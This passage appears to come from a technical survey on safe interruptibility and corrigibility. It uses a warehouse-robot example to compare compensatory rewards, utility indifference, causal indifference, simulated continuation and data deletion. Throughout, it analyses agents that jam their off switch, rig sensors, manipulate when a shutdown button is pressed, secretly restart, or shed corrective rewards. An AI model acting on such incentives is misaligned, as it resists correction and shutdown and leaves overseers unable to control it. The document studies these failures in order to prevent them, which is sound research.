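C = (1 + 0.9V) − (0 + 0.9V) = 1.

V cancels out, so the designer needs to know only the reward for a box.

Suppose the designer compensates the robot with some other amount, c. With rain on half the trips, the value of always going out is 4.74 × (0.5 + 0.5c). At c = 1 the value is 4.74, the same as in dry weather. Sorting is still worth 4.00, so the robot stays inside unless c is more than about 0.69.

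A payment between 0.69 and 1 is enough to make the robot go outside, but it doesn't fully make up for the reward the robot loses in each shutdown. Suppose again that the robot can use one step, for no reward, to jam its off switch permanently, which is worth 4.26. Suppose it can also use one step to rig its rain sensor so that somebody fetches it from every trip.

| Payment per shutdown | Always go out | Jam the switch first | Rig the sensor first | Best option |
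|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 4.26 | 0 | Jam |
| 0.75 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 3.20 | Jam |
| 0.9 | 4.50 | 4.26 | 3.84 | Go out |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 4.26 | Go out |
| 1.2 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 5.12 | Go out |
| 1.5 | 5.92 | 4.26 | 6.39 | Rig |

Any payment between 0.8 and 1.25 is accurate enough to prevent both kinds of tampering, because each kind takes the robot a step. If tampering took no steps, only a payment of exactly 1 would prevent both.

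Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a general version of this result. Their agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The agent will accept a loss to keep them from pressing the button if shutting down is worth too little to it, or to make them press it if shutting down is worth too much. The second case can be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that somebody shuts it down.

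### From a detonator to a change of goals

The idea began with Armstrong's 2010 report *Utility indifference*, which imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person who can destroy it with a detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. Its makers could remove that reason by making destruction worth as much to the AI as successful misbehaviour, but they don't know how much the AI values misbehaviour.

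Armstrong's solution works without that knowledge. It uses the AI's *utility function*, a rule that gives a number to every way the world might go, much as a discounted total of rewards does. The detonator works only if a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, comes out one way. For each history up to that event, let E₁ be the possible continuations in which the detonator works and E₀ those in which it doesn't. Every continuation ω in E₁ gets a new utility,

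v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where u is the old utility and U is its average over a set of continuations. The two sets now have the same average, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. The makers can then set the odds so that the detonator almost always works.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends this to an agent whose goals people want to change while it runs. When the agent switches from utility u to utility v, its total becomes

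v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + constants from earlier changes.

The first expectation removes what the agent expects to gain under its new goal, and the second adds what it would have expected to gain if the change had failed. To make this condition precise, Armstrong passes the signal through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

Armstrong proves that this agent pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change. In one step of the proof, the agent can collect a small amount of u now or a larger amount later. It waits for the larger amount even though it can predict that it will be pursuing v by then and won't collect it, so it gets neither. The compensated warehouse robot behaves similarly when it keeps going out in the rain, as the Q-learning robot does, although the work it completes is worth less than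 sorting would be.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend the method to agents that maximise expected reward, and call the added reward a *corrective reward*. Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses 1 if a spot check finds a wrong decision and earns 1 for each drink it sells to somebody with a wristband. If it maximises the sum of the two rewards, its best policy is to give everybody a wristband, which earns about 0.99 per guest, compared with 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. When the robot moves to the bar, a corrective reward cancels the expected reward from selling drinks, so it no longer has that reason to hand out extra wristbands.

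### Knowing what an interruption costs

Interruptions bias an agent by lowering the reward it expects from the work people interrupt. The argument for compensation is that adding back the lost reward gives each policy the value it has in the intended task, so an agent that ranks policies by value will learn what it would have learned without interruptions.

The first step doesn't account for the experience that an interruption takes away. A robot that somebody fetches from every trip never learns how much reward a box brings, however well the designer compensates it. If enough trips run to the end, though, the missing experience mainly slows learning.

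The second step is harder to secure, since somebody has to know the size of the loss. For a one-step shutdown it is just the reward for a box. For a ten-step shutdown the robot also loses working time, and the payment becomes

C = (1 + 0.9V) − 0.9¹⁰V = 1 + 0.551V.

When V is 4.74, its dry-weather value, the correct payment is 3.61. If the designer kept paying 1, always going out to carry would be worth only 2.05, and the robot would stay inside and sort. Carrying is better than sorting only if the payment is above about 2.89, so underestimating the correct payment by a little more than 20% would bring back the original bias.

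That estimate depends on V, the value of good behaviour in the intended task, and the robot is supposed to be learning V. A designer who knew V for a complicated job would already know a great deal about how to do it. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent has a correct model of the world. *Enter the Matrix* adds that a learning agent may still assign the highest value to disabling the button if the compensating reward doesn't reach the right states.

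### Following the agent's estimates

A designer who worked out the final value of V could still pay the wrong amount during training. Suppose the robot is new to the job and V is 2 in its table. By its own estimates, it loses 1 + 0.551 × 2 = 2.10 in a ten-step shutdown. A payment of 3.61 exceeds that loss by about 1.5, so the robot would at first learn to prefer shutdowns. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that if an agent's model of the world differs from the truth, the designer should calculate the payment from the agent's model.

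The loss can also change after training. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more, so it would lose more if it were shut down, and compensation that used to make it indifferent is too small.

The obvious remedy is to calculate the payment from the robot's current table each time. Call its present estimate V̂. After a ten-step shutdown, the algorithm counts the payment plus the discounted value of being Inside again:

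(1 + 0.9V̂ − 0.9¹⁰V̂) + 0.9¹⁰V̂ = 1 + 0.9V̂.

For any V̂, this is exactly the result of a finished trip, so the interruption adds no bias at any stage of training.

The 1 in that formula is the reward for a box, which the robot may also have to estimate. If it replaces the 1 with its current estimate for carrying, an interrupted trip always confirms the estimate already in the table. Only finished trips can then correct a mistake, so the mistake would remain if somebody interrupted every trip.

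### When the agent can raise its own payment

Even an accurate payment can go wrong if the agent can affect how somebody calculates it. Soares and colleagues show this for their own version of the method, in which an agent that has taken action a₁ and observes a press receives the correction

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

U_N is the utility of normal work and U_S the utility of shutting down properly. The correction makes the agent expect the same total whether or not anybody presses the button. That total is E[U_N | no press; a₁], the average utility of normal work when nobody presses it.

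The agent can raise this average by controlling when the button is pressed, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the average without a press rises to 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails as well.

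The same trick would work in the warehouse. Take the one-choice version in dry weather, and suppose that half the boxes outside are empty and earn 0. A trip is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should sort for 0.6. But suppose the robot can call a person to fetch it, and the designer sets the payment for an interrupted trip at the average reward for finished trips. If the robot calls whenever its box is empty, every finished trip earns 1, so the payment and the value of a trip both rise to 1. The robot then goes outside instead of sorting, and a person has to fetch it on half its trips.

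Armstrong's random device offers a way around this. Suppose the device blocks one call in a hundred, and the robot then has to finish its trip with an empty box and earns 0. If the designer sets the payment to the average reward from blocked calls, the payment is 0 and the robot gains nothing by calling. Armstrong wanted the chance of blocking to be extremely small, which is fine for an agent that can calculate the average from a model. A robot that learns from experience needs enough blocked calls to estimate the average, so some interruptions have to fail, as with θ in Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme.

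The agent could also exploit the negative term in the formula, because it may gain by making the quantity after the minus sign look smaller. For example, a robot that could secretly restart itself after one step would collect 3.61 for a ten-step shutdown but lose only 1. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected to the term on the principle that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

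### No reason to keep the button working

The most serious objection in *Corrigibility* applies even if the payment is exactly right. An agent that loses nothing when somebody shuts it down still has no incentive to be easy to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it won't if that takes even a little extra work, however bad the result of an incomplete shutdown.

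The correction causes this. If the machines don't stop, U_S is low, but the correction subtracts the expected value of U_S and so cancels the loss. It also includes everything the agent would have achieved in normal work, so the agent still gains the small saving in effort. Soares and colleagues point out that this follows from the designer's wish for the agent to behave exactly like a normal one until somebody presses the button, since a normal agent wouldn't put any effort into shutdown either.

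They believe Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but say it leads the agent to take bad gambles. Armstrong is less confident. He accepts that an indifferent AI might take the button apart if it needed the materials, and concludes that indifference must be "combined with more active measures". He also says the agent will trade away, for a tiny gain now, anything it might value after the change, and calls this a necessary feature of the method. His formula cancels the new utility in the same way, so the objection seems to apply to it too.

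Armstrong and O'Rourke notice a related weakness. An agent would expect neither a gain nor a loss from deleting its corrective reward, so it has no reason to keep the correction in place. They suggest multiplying the value of what follows the change by 1 − ε, for some small ε, before subtracting it, which leaves the agent a small stake in the later reward. That stake would also give it some reason to protect the switch, but if ε were 0.01, the agent would bear only a hundredth of the loss from a failed shutdown.

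Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when utility indifference produces an agent that shuts down on request. First, indifference must be enough to ensure that the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. Second, the agent must still be able to shut down, whatever it has done earlier. Third, both answers from the person must remain possible under every policy. Fourth, stopping must not itself do harm. The agent on the building site fails the second condition, and utility indifference gives it no reason to keep itself able to shut down.

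The repair they discuss is *causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)],

where R_N is the reward for normal work and R_S the reward for shutting down. The "do" means that the calculation fixes the person's instruction by assumption, so the agent can't gain by influencing it. It still has to prepare for both instructions. Suppose a shortcut to the boxes would save the robot 0.1 but cut the cable to its stop button, and that R_S contains a penalty of 10 for failing to stop. A robot with ordinary compensation would take the shortcut. With causal indifference the shortcut scores 0.1 − 10, so the robot goes round.

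Causal indifference also removes the reason to build the arm. If the calculation assumes that nobody presses the button, the coin still lands heads only half the time, so the arm doesn't raise the agent's expected value. Soares and colleagues had suggested that this kind of reasoning might help. But the designer still has to define what counts as shutting down, which they note is difficult for an agent halfway through a construction project. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, and taking down the unfinished building could keep part of the agent running for days. Carey and Everitt add that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the person properly informed.

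### Keeping the interrupted agent in a simulation

*Enter the Matrix*, by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, proposes letting an interrupted agent keep earning reward in a simulation of its environment instead of giving it a calculated amount as compensation. Nobody then has to estimate the lost reward in advance.

They tested this in a grid world with a Q-learning agent. The agent earns 10 points for each step in a goal cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walks a fixed route, moving every five steps, and sometimes enters a cell with a red button. The program then moves the agent away from the goal in a random direction until the person leaves the button. The agent can disable the button by going to the red cell itself. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

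In the table, the steps away from the goal follow from the total reward.

| When people interrupt | Total reward in a trial | Steps away from the goal, by reward | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
| During training, with the full simulation | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| During training, with an abrupt return | 9,758 | 22 | No |

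Disabling the button took the agent only two extra steps and saved it hundreds, which explains why ordinary Q-learning found this policy. The agent that was interrupted only after training lost more than 4,000 points but had never learned a reason to go near the button.

With the full simulation, the agent received the highest possible total even though the real robot spent 263 steps away from the goal or on its way back. Based on the robot's real position, the total would have been about 7,070. As with any compensatory reward, the agent's total no longer measures the work it did.

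The last row shows that if the operator just hands back control, the agent starts away from the goal and loses reward as it walks back. The full method therefore runs two copies of the agent. One controls the real robot with a fixed policy, while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. When the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward it has seen, the program deletes the simulated copy and transfers what it learned to the real one.

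This gradual return can determine whether the agent disables the button. Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and raised the reward outside the goal from −1 to 0. The agent then disabled the button every time when the return was abrupt, but still left it alone with the full method.

The method needs a simulation that gives the same average reward as the real task. If virtual deliveries always succeeded but the real robot dropped one box in ten, each simulated trip would earn 1 where a real one earned 0.9 on average, and the robot would have a reason to seek interruptions. If the virtual job were harder than the real one, the robot would have a reason to avoid interruptions. The robot must also have already learned how to return to its work when an interruption ends, and it must not be able to inspect or change the program that switches its inputs. Riedl and Harrison don't prove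 that the agent can never learn to disable the button, and their grid contains only one source of positive reward.

### Compensation or a different learning rule

Compensation and a change of learning rule sometimes come to the same thing. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the correction needed when somebody overrides the agent's next action. For Q-learning it is zero, because the update doesn't depend on that action. For Sarsa it is

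αγ [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)],

where a is the action the agent would have taken and a′ the one it was forced to take. When an operator makes the warehouse robot return without a box, the two entries are 5.26 and 4.26. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. That is just enough to bring Sarsa's estimate for going out back from 4.65 to 4.74, and it turns Sarsa's update into Safe Sarsa's.

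The designer shouldn't apply both repairs at once. If a Q-learning robot logged each forced return as its own action and also received an extra reward of 1 for it, the entry for returning would rise from 4.26 to almost 5.26. Returning empty-handed would then look about as good as carrying a box.

| | Compensatory reward | Q-learning or Safe Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | The reward lost, including lost time | A log of the action the agent carried out |
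| A person lifts the robot and carries it in | Works if the payment is right | The bias remains |
| An evolution strategy does the learning | Works if the payment is right | Not available |
| The first estimates are wrong | A fixed payment stays wrong | Experience corrects them if the agent keeps trying every action |

Compensating the agent for lost reward covers more cases because it changes the reward itself. It works even when a person lifts the robot. With a compensating reward of 1, an evolution strategy no longer favours jamming the switch.

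Changing the learning rule tolerates mistakes better than compensating the robot does. If a Q-learning robot starts with an estimate of 3 for carrying a box, finished trips will gradually raise it to 5.26, and nobody has to know the right figure beforehand. But if the designer sets the compensation at 0.6 instead of 1, always going out is worth 3.79, and the robot will settle on sorting however long it trains. Calculating the compensation from the robot's own estimates avoids this, provided that enough trips finish and the robot can't manipulate the calculation.

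Q-learning or Safe Sarsa is therefore the safer choice for an operator who can override the robot's actions. If somebody has to pick the robot up, compensation is more practical when the shutdown is short and the lost reward is easy to measure, as it is for a single box.

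## Deleting interrupted runs and marking them as ended

A designer can also edit the record that the robot learns from, instead of changing the algorithm or the reward. The obvious edit is to delete every interrupted run. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that this is likely to introduce its own bias, and they cite an example from a forum post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*.

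In the post, an agent chooses between two actions. Apart from a common discount factor, action *b* is worth 1/2 and action *a* is worth 1/3, so the agent should choose *b*. Some of the runs that begin with *a* pass through a state where somebody always interrupts. If the designer deletes those runs, only the better outcomes of *a* remain. The estimated value of *a* then rises to 2/3, so the agent switches to *a* and enters the interrupted state more often.

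### When deletion works

Deletion works in the rain example. In the one-choice version, a robot that learns only from finished trips gets a reward of 1 every time, so its estimate for a trip settles at 1, as the designer intended. The designer doesn't need to know how often it rains, and the result is the same whether a person carries the robot in or a signal drives it back.

The estimate for an action a comes out right if the deleted runs would have earned the same on average as the ones that remain:

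E[R | a, run kept] = E[R | a],

where R is what a run would earn without interruptions. Rain satisfies this if it falls on good and bad trips alike. It might not if the trips differ in length. Suppose half the boxes are heavy and earn 1.5, and the other half are light and earn 0.5, so that an average trip still earns 1. If rain stops three in four of the slow trips with heavy boxes but only one in four of the quick ones, it still stops half of all trips, yet the finished trips average only 0.75.

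The error is larger when people interrupt because of what is about to happen. Suppose the robot can also use a ramp. Without interruptions, it would get down safely half the time, for a reward of 1, and fall the other half, for a reward of −5, so the ramp is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. Now suppose an operator stops the robot just before every fall.

| Treatment of the stopped runs | Estimate for the ramp | Choice, with sorting at 0.6 |
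|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the robot | −2 | Sort |
| Keep them, with a reward of 0 | 0.5 | Sort |
| Delete them | 1 | Use the ramp |

Keeping the stopped runs also gives the wrong figure, but it leads to the right choice, because the lost reward still counts against the ramp.

If the operator catches a fraction q of the falls, the estimate after deletion is (5q − 4) / (2 − q). This is 0.45 when q is 0.9 and 0.71 when q is 0.95, so a more reliable operator makes the ramp look safer to the robot. The forum post also notes that the bias remains if the chance of interruption is constant and close to 1.

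### Deletion and policy gradients

The robot making these estimates keeps a separate average for each job. Deleting half the trips makes the average for trips take longer to settle but doesn't lower it. REINFORCE doesn't keep such averages, and what it learns depends on both the number of runs and their rewards.

At even odds, with rain on half the trips and every run kept, the average push was −0.025. The rained-off trips contributed nothing to that figure, so deleting them changes nothing:

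1/4 × 0.5 − 1/2 × 0.3 = −0.025.

Replacing the deleted runs with new ones doesn't help if the robot chooses its job again for each run, because it will still be sorting in two-thirds of the surviving runs.

The designer can correct this by giving each finished trip a weight of 2, which is one divided by the chance that a trip finishes. The average push is then 2 × 1/4 × 0.5 − 1/2 × 0.3 = +0.100, the same as in dry weather. Repeating each rained-off trip until it finishes has the same effect.

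If the algorithm subtracts a baseline b from every reward, the push without weights becomes −0.025 + 0.125b. The baseline affects the push because actions in the remaining runs no longer occur with the probabilities the robot's own policy gives them.

The push turns positive once the baseline b exceeds 0.2. If b is the average reward of the surviving runs, 0.73, the push is +0.067, which is in the right direction but two-thirds as strong as it should be. Any baseline between 0.6 and 1 gives the right direction here, because finished trips then score above it and sorting scores below it. But a running average that starts at 0 would push the robot indoors until the average passed 0.2. With the weights in place, the push is +0.100 for every b.

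If the operator catches every fall on the ramp, weighting the runs can't correct the estimate. If the operator misses one fall in twenty, giving each recorded fall a weight of 20 restores the average of −2. But this requires knowing the miss rate, and the correction depends on the one run in forty that ends in a fall.

### When uninterrupted runs become rare

The forum post mentions this kind of correction but warns that it has problems too. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* analyses these problems for an agent that averages the total rewards of complete runs. The agent estimates the value of its own policy, but in each state during run n it follows a different policy with probability θₙ. Armstrong describes this as a mixture of policies, but it has the same form as the interruption scheme.

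To weight the reward from each run, the agent takes the same probability ratios that correct policy search for overrides and multiplies them together over every later action in the run. Armstrong proves that the weighted averages converge to the correct values if θₙ stays below some fixed number less than 1, or if it equals 1 − 1/log n. The agent's own policy must also have some chance of reaching every state and action.

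If θₙ rises faster, the averages can fail to converge even though every possible run keeps occurring. In Armstrong's counterexample, one action gives a reward of −1 and another gives −3. The agent's own policy chooses between them by tossing a coin, so the correct value of that policy is −2. The other policy always takes the action with reward −3, and θₙ is 1 − 1/(n log n).

Around the thousandth run, the agent has about one chance in 14,000 of taking the action with the smaller penalty. If it does, that run gets a weight of about 6,900. Suppose this happens for the first time on run 1,000. Dividing the weighted total by the number of runs gives an estimate of about −8.4, while dividing it by the sum of the weights gives about −1.1. Such jumps never stop, so neither estimate settles at −2.

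One of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove safe for Q-learning sets θ to 1 − c′/√n. Applied run by run, this schedule raises θ too fast to meet Armstrong's condition. The weighted averages might still converge, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Q-learning doesn't have this problem because it learns from single steps and doesn't need the weights.

Overrides that depend on one another cause a further problem. Armstrong describes a task in which the agent would earn 1 in each of two states. Each state has a one-half chance of an override, but on every run that visits both, the agent is overridden in exactly one. No run earns 2, so no weighting of the runs can recover that total. An operator who always stopped a robot exactly once per shift could create the same pattern.

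### Deleting one step

Deleting only the interrupted step does less damage than deleting the whole run. In the stepwise version, a person carries the robot in from the rain. The designer deletes the log line in which the robot tried to carry a box and ended up Inside with nothing, but keeps the previous line, in which the robot went out.

The entry for carrying is now updated only on dry trips, so it settles at 5.26, and Q-learning gives going out a value of 4.74, as in the intended task. Deleting one line therefore solves the case where none of the robot's own actions matches the interruption, which Q-learning could not handle alone. Deletion also works for Sarsa, because the next action in Sarsa's update is the attempt to carry.

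The ramp also becomes easier to handle if the log includes a state called Edge. The designer keeps the record that half the runs reach the edge and deletes only the steps in which the operator stops the robot there. If the operator always stops it, the estimated value of continuing from Edge stays at its initial value. If that value is 0, the ramp is worth 0.5, ignoring discounting. If the operator misses one fall in twenty, the estimate eventually reaches −5 and the ramp's value reaches −2, and nobody needs to know the miss rate.

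El Mhamdi and colleagues give the general rule. After deletion, the agent sees action a in state x lead to state y and reward r with probability

P(y, r, step kept | x, a) / P(step kept | x, a).

After deletion, the probability of a result among the remaining steps equals the true probability if the chance of an interruption depends only on the state and the action, not on the result. But if people interrupt every step that leads to a particular state, deletion makes that state look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same forum example that Orseau and Armstrong cite.

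### Several agents learning at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues needed the rule for agents that learn together. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility requires an agent's policy to become optimal, but with several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and their policies may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replaced it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which doesn't require optimality.

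Its condition on exploration is that some schedule of θ tends to 1 and still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. Its condition on updates is that θ must not affect what an agent learns from a given experience:

P(Qₜ₊₁ | all tables, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | all tables, sₜ, aₜ).

Here Qₜ₊₁ is the agent's next table of action values, "all tables" means every agent's current table, and sₜ and aₜ are the current state and action. This condition applies to each update separately, so interruptions can still make some updates more frequent than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect which of several stable outcomes the agents reach.

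Agents that see only their own actions, called *independent learners*, can fail the condition on updates even with Q-learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1, each with probability θ at every step.

Suppose θ is 0.9. The first agent's partner then plays 1 at least nine times in ten, so the first agent learns to prefer 1. The second agent's partner plays 0 at least nine times in ten, so the second agent learns to prefer 0. When the interruptions stop, the first plays 1 and the second plays 0, and they get no reward except when one of them explores.

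The remedy is to signal to each agent after every step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have it delete the step if so. The remaining steps include only actions that its partners chose themselves, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents with a neutral update rule then satisfy both conditions. In their example of two cars on a narrow road, Bob's car would have to ignore the moments when Adam takes the wheel and brakes. Adam's brake lights would not be enough as the signal, because they also come on when his car brakes by itself.

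This deletion discards a lot of data. If two agents are interrupted independently, each with probability θ = 0.9, it leaves only one step in a hundred. With m agents the share left is (1 − θ)ᵐ, so the more agents there are, the more slowly θ has to rise.

One of the paper's two schedules shrinks both the exploration rate and 1 − θ like one over the mth root of n, where n is the number of visits to a state. As printed, this seems too fast, because the chance that all m agents explore and none is interrupted then shrinks like 1/n². That has a finite sum, so the agents might stop trying some combinations of actions. With the 2mth root, the chance would shrink like 1/n, as the proof requires, and the schedule for a single agent would use the same square root as Orseau and Armstrong's. The other schedule, based on log t, doesn't have this problem.

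The proofs also assume that the agents store their learned values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push it into. They suggest training it more often on stored steps from times when the agents had gone a long time without interruption, but leave this to future work.

### Ended or cut off

A designer who keeps interrupted *episodes* (runs of a task) has to decide how to record their last step. In a *termination*, the episode has really ended and no more reward can be earned, so the algorithm should count only the last reward, r. In a *truncation*, the recording stopped while the task could have continued, so the algorithm should count r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which the recording stopped.

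In the stepwise version, a shutdown leaves the robot Inside, ready to work again. Suppose the program instead records every shutdown as a real end. With rain on half the trips, the value of always going out is

V = 0.9 × [0.5 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.5 × 0] = 0.76,

down from 2.37. According to the record, the robot loses both the box and everything it would have earned afterwards. Sorting now has the higher value once people interrupt a little over 3% of trips, compared with 16% before.

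False ends can also create the opposite bias. If every reward in the stepwise version is lowered by 1, sorting earns −0.6, a delivered box earns 0 and every other step earns −1. In an endless task, this doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's value by 10. But if the program records shutdowns as ends, a shutdown also ends the losses, so always going out is worth −2.44, while always sorting is worth −6. The same recording mistake that kept the robot indoors when the rewards were positive now gives it a reason to seek the rain.

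Marking the shutdown as a cut-off, with the robot Inside, brings the original value back only to 2.37, not to 4.74, because the record still contains a trip without a box. To get 4.74, the designer has to make the cut one step earlier, while the robot is Outside, which amounts to deleting the interrupted step.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested whether false ends can teach an agent to avoid interventions without any penalty. The experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Training started from an existing policy and adjusted it while a simulated supervisor could trigger an emergency stop.

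Their method normally gives a reward of −1 for each stop. In this test they set it to 0, so the policy should have stayed close to the one it started from. But the program recorded each stop as the real end of the run. The policy learned to avoid the stops, and its success rate collapsed.

Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can't collect more reward after an episode ends. Their method rewards the policy for staying close to the original one, so the policy loses that reward when an episode ends early, even if the stop itself carries no penalty. They therefore record stops as cut-offs and count −1 + γV(s′) for each.

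The collapse in landings would be weak evidence by itself. In another simulated task, a policy trained with a reward of 0 also collapsed because of how the program represented the original policy's probabilities. Pronovost and colleagues corrected this problem in all their experiments. The fall in the number of stops is better evidence, because a false end should cause such a fall.

Recording the stop correctly doesn't recover what the agent would have seen afterwards. When random, unnecessary stops affected 99% of runs, the success rate of Pronovost and colleagues' full method fell from 99% to 61%. They attribute the drop to the missing later states.

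### Answers that reach a length limit

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice. They usually limit the length of an answer, and a program stops the model at the limit. This cut-off doesn't reflect anyone's judgment that the answer was going wrong, but it does depend on what the model was doing, because some ways of solving a problem take longer than others.

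Suppose a model can use a short method or a long one. The short method always fits within the limit and is right 70% of the time. The long method fits half the time, and when it fits, it is right 90% of the time. The developer can count unfinished answers as wrong or delete them.

| Unfinished answers that would have been right | Long method without a limit | Unfinished answers counted as wrong | Unfinished answers deleted |
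|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| 30% | 60% | 45% | 90% |

In the first row, counting unfinished answers as wrong makes the better method look worse than the short method. In the second, deleting unfinished answers makes the worse method look better, as it did with the ramp. The second case is more likely if answers run long because the problems are hard or the model has stopped making progress. With a policy-gradient method, the effect of deletion would also depend on the baseline, as it did in the warehouse.

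Treating the answer as cut off would require estimating the value of an unfinished answer. REINFORCE has no critic to provide this estimate. A method with a critic can provide one, though it may be inaccurate if the model has rarely finished such answers.

The right treatment also depends on why the limit exists. If the limit will also apply when people use the model, it is part of the intended task, and 45% is the correct figure in both rows because an unfinished answer is useless to the user. If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, the developer can lift it for a random sample of answers and see how many turn out right. Doing the same check on the ramp would mean letting the robot fall.

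## When the agent should learn from an intervention

The repairs so far all aim to make the robot learn what it would have learned without being stopped. That aim is right when people stop the robot because of rain. But people often stop a robot because it is about to do something wrong, and a robot that learns nothing from those stops will do the wrong thing when nobody is watching.

Suppose the quickest way to the boxes runs through an aisle where people work. In the one-choice version, a trip through the aisle is worth 1, a longer route round the building is worth 0.8, and sorting is still worth 0.6. On one aisle trip in twenty, the robot is about to hit somebody and an operator stops it. The designer never thought about collisions, so the reward function has no penalty for them.

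A robot that disregards the stops learns that the aisle is worth the full 1 and always takes it. It meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, since it acts as if nobody would interrupt it again. If people do stop interrupting it, it will hit someone on about one trip in twenty.

Adding a collision penalty to the reward function might not help. As with the ramp, an operator who stops the robot before every collision keeps it from ever experiencing the penalty, so the stop may be the only evidence the robot gets.

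### Rain stops and near collisions

A stop just before a collision is a judgement of the robot's conduct, but a stop for rain is not, because the robot was doing its job properly when the rain came. In this example, both happen in the same warehouse. Rain ends half of all trips, whichever route the robot takes, and one in twenty dry trips through the aisle ends in a near collision. An interrupted trip earns 0 unless the designer adds a penalty.

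| How the designer treats the stops | Aisle | Long route | Choice, with sorting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every stop from learning | 1 | 0.8 | Aisle |
| Count every stop as a trip worth 0 | 0.48 | 0.4 | Sort |
| Penalise every stop by 10 | −4.78 | −4.6 | Sort |
| Hide rain stops, count near collisions as 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | Aisle |
| Hide rain stops, penalise near collisions by 10 | 0.45 | 0.8 | Long route |

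Only the last treatment produces the behaviour the designer wants. The fourth treatment fails because near collisions are rare, so the robot loses few boxes to them. The robot will favour the long route only if the penalty exceeds 3.

Some stops are harder to classify. An operator might fetch the robot in the rain because it takes corners too fast on wet concrete. Or a robot with a camera might drive out under a black cloud. In both cases it is raining, but the operator could fairly say the robot should have acted differently.

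The log alone doesn't show whether the robot should learn from a stop. Near collisions happen only in the aisle and rain stops the robot only outdoors, so in both cases the chance of a stop depends on what the robot chose to do. The operator has to say whether the robot should have acted differently, given what it could observe. If so, the stop should count against the specific mistake, such as cornering fast on a wet floor, rather than against outdoor work in general. The robot can learn this only if its record of states and actions includes its speed and whether the floor was wet.

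### Penalising the actions people block

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) avoided mixed cases by having the overseer step in only to block catastrophic actions, meaning those that are unacceptable under any circumstances. In the experiments, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over supervising the agent.

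Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe in Pong, as did shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders. The agents caused no catastrophes in either game and still played well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

Saunders and colleagues point out that frequent blocking changes the game's transition function, so the agent learns an interrupted task. The change is deliberate here, and they saw no harm to learning compared with agents that received only the penalty.

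A person blocked the penalty-only agents' catastrophes at first. Afterwards nobody blocked them, but they received a large penalty for each catastrophe. The agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network gradually forgot what it had learned about the penalty and had to make the mistake again. A Pong agent that was still learning attempted about one catastrophe every 80 episodes, even under the Blocker. When Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action, it attempted none. So the effect of past interventions can fade in an agent that keeps learning, and good behaviour under supervision is not enough reason to remove the supervisor.

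*RLIF*, a method that Luo, Dong and colleagues published in 2024, relies on interventions even more heavily. It treats each intervention as negative reward and needs no other reward, which helps when nobody can write a reward function for the task. In its simplest form, the agent gets −1 when a person intervenes and 0 at every other step.

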